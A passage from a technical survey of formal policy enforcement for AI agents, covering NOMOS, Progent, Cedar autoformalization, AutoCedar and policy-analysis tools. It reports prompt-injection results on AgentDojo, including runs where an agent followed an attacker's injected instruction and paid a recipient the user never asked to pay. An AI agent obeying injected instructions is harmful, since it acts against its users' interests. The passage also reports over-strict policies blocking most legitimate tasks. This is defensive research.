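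On airline tasks, NOMOS did slightly but significantly better than the 16 handwritten rules (42.8% task success). It did not significantly beat rules compiled by a frontier model (46.4%) or the slower language-model checker from Section 1 (47.2%).

NOMOS also did well against prompt injection in AgentDojo's banking tasks:

| Defense | Attack success | Success on tasks without attacks |
|---|---|---|
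| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 83.3% |
| Offering only selected tools | 11.8% | 58.3% |
| Progent, with generated policies | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0% | 70.8% |

AgentDojo has no security policy, so NOMOS's developers wrote one for these tasks and revised it after seeing the legitimate tasks. This gave NOMOS an advantage over Progent (Section 5), which had to derive a policy from each request. For example, a user's request to pay a bill does not contain the recipient's account number, so Progent's policy may let an attacker's number through. NOMOS blocks the attacker's number because the user never named it and it is not in the transaction history. For the same reason, NOMOS blocks the legitimate payment if the recipient's number appears only in the bill.

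NOMOS reduces success on legitimate tasks much more in Slack, where agents often act on names and addresses they find by reading. It cut the success rate of attacks there from 70.5% to 0%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%.

### Coverage and excessive strictness

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translate an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar. Cedar's own tools check each draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a second language model judges whether the draft matches the original text.

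They tested this on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Other researchers had written the policy and enforced 23 of its rules with handwritten checks. With these checks in place, 300 recorded runs on ordinary tasks violated none of the 23 rules. The translated policy would have blocked 167 of those runs.

Mondl and colleagues attribute the difference to better coverage of the document. That is probably part of the reason, but the policy also blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The two rules that blocked the most calls require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a change. A replay cannot show whether the agent would have met these requirements after a refusal and then finished its task, and Mondl and colleagues did not measure task success. They warn that developers may switch off protections that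 are too narrow.

According to *NOMOS*, the FORGE system uses a language model to translate policies into Datalog, and raised the success rate on six selected τ²-bench tasks from 58% to 98%. Winston and colleagues translate rules for tool use into solver constraints, with human guidance, and run an SMT solver at every tool call. *MANTRA* (2026) uses a solver to test the translation itself. It generates compliance checks, such as "check the inventory before assigning a warehouse picker", and a separate model of what each tool requires and changes. The solver then searches for a sequence of calls, up to a fixed length, on which the checks and the model conflict.

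People still do part of the work. Formalizing the policies for each of three benchmarks took a few hours in *Soteria* (2026), a system that plans an agent's tool calls and enforces rules on them. People spent most of this time reading the policy and checking the generated output, and a later audit still found wrong and missing rules. For LEANGUARD, Sankar and colleagues formalized only the parts of the τ²-bench policies that checks on tool calls can enforce, which took 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean.

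### Stating the intention separately

A solver can detect a policy that is too loose or too strict only if somebody states formally what the policy should allow. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) creates this statement before the model writes the policy. The model turns each sentence of the requirements into a short Cedar condition, and a reviewer (a person or another model) approves each condition. A program combines the approved conditions into "floors", requests that the policy must allow, and "ceilings", which limit what it may allow. The model then drafts a policy. If the draft violates a floor or ceiling, the solver's result shows whether to loosen or tighten it.

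In their example, band members may download an album's tracks, "the producer may also download any track", and no one may download an embargoed track. The word "also" gives the producer a separate permission. Without it, the sentence could mean that only a band member who is the producer may download. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from the finished policy, the solver returned a request by the producer to download an embargoed track. The solver could detect the missing rule because the ceiling included the embargo.

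On 200 test cases with known correct policies, AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. It did not finish in three cases. In the other 19, the policy passed every check but was wrong because the floors or ceilings were wrong. Seventeen of these errors were dangerous because the floor required the policy to allow requests that it should have denied. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested the system with human reviewers, who might catch more of these errors or approve them out of fatigue.

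### Errors that only a person can recognize

The solver checks from Section 4 catch impossible conditions, rules that allow every request and edits that allow something new, but not a wrong threshold. If an author types 5000 instead of 500 as the refund limit, the rule still fits the schema, allows some requests and denies others, and nothing in the policy shows that the number is wrong. The checks also cannot detect a rule that is missing from both the document and the policy. In NOMOS's banking tests, the policy let the agent pay anyone in the account's transaction history. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent responded to the attacker's instruction by paying a known recipient whom the user had not asked it to pay. The monitor enforced the policy correctly each time, but the policy did not require the user to have requested the payment.

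A person who knows what the company wants can recognize such errors if a tool shows what the policy allows. *Margrave* (Dougherty, 2012) describes a tool that presents concrete situations instead of asking the user for a property to prove. Its change-impact analysis lists the situations in which an old and a new policy differ.

Suppose a conference lets reviewers submit a review of a paper if they have no conflict of interest with it. They can read the paper's scores if they have submitted a review and have no conflict. The new policy lets them submit a review if they are assigned to the paper, and read the scores once they have submitted one.

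| Action | Allowed only by the old policy | Allowed only by the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a review | No conflict and no assignment | A conflict and an assignment |
| Read the scores | Never | A submitted review and a conflict |

Nobody had to ask about conflicts of interest to get this result. The last column prompts the reader to ask whether the conference could assign a paper to someone with a conflict. If its assignment procedure prevents that, the new policy allows nothing in practice that the old one didn't.

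The same analysis would help the company if an editor changed R1 to permit deleting files unused for 30 days instead of temporary files. Cedar's comparison would report that the two policies are incomparable. Margrave could show an example, such as an old contract that is not temporary, and the editor would probably see the mistake at once.

Margrave leaves unnecessary objects and facts out of its examples. For many questions, it can calculate the most objects an example could need, using an extension of the decidable class from Section 2 in which every ∃ precedes every ∀. If it finds no difference up to that size, there is none.

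Change-impact analysis requires an earlier version that somebody trusts. For a new policy, an administrator needs a description of everything it allows. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents PolicySummarizer, which produces such descriptions for cloud policies. In one example, a musician's policy contains a double negative that is hard to read. It allows everyone to read every file, then denies access to all files except those matching two patterns. The tool builds a finite automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the allowed requests, and converts it into a text pattern. A language model then simplifies the pattern, which in this example describes audio files in one folder and lyrics in another. A musician who meant to share only the audio would see that the policy also shares the lyrics.

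The simplified pattern could be wrong, so the tool measures its similarity to the exact one by counting the requests that match each. If the similarity is below a threshold set by the user, the tool shows the exact pattern instead. Across 746 policies, the average similarity was 0.93. Even at that level, the simplified pattern can leave out a small group of important requests, so an administrator who needs certainty has to read the exact one. In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing a policy change from 39% to 93% on the hardest task.

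Asking a language model to explain the policy would be simpler, but a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the model has understood it. In the same paper, Vatsa and colleagues had models explain 587 policies and then, in a fresh session, rebuild each policy from the explanation. The best model, Grok 3, produced an equivalent policy 93.7% of the time, but models without a reasoning mode did so only 15.4% to 45.8% of the time. Even when given the original policy, reasoning models correctly predicted the decision for only 59% to 68% of test requests, where guessing would give about 50%. These models are now old, and newer ones may do much better.

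Someone reading a list of allowed requests can spot an unwanted permission more easily than a missing one, because the missing one isn't on the list to be noticed. A company can look for missing permissions by replaying past legitimate tool calls, as NOMOS does, and checking which ones the new policy would refuse.
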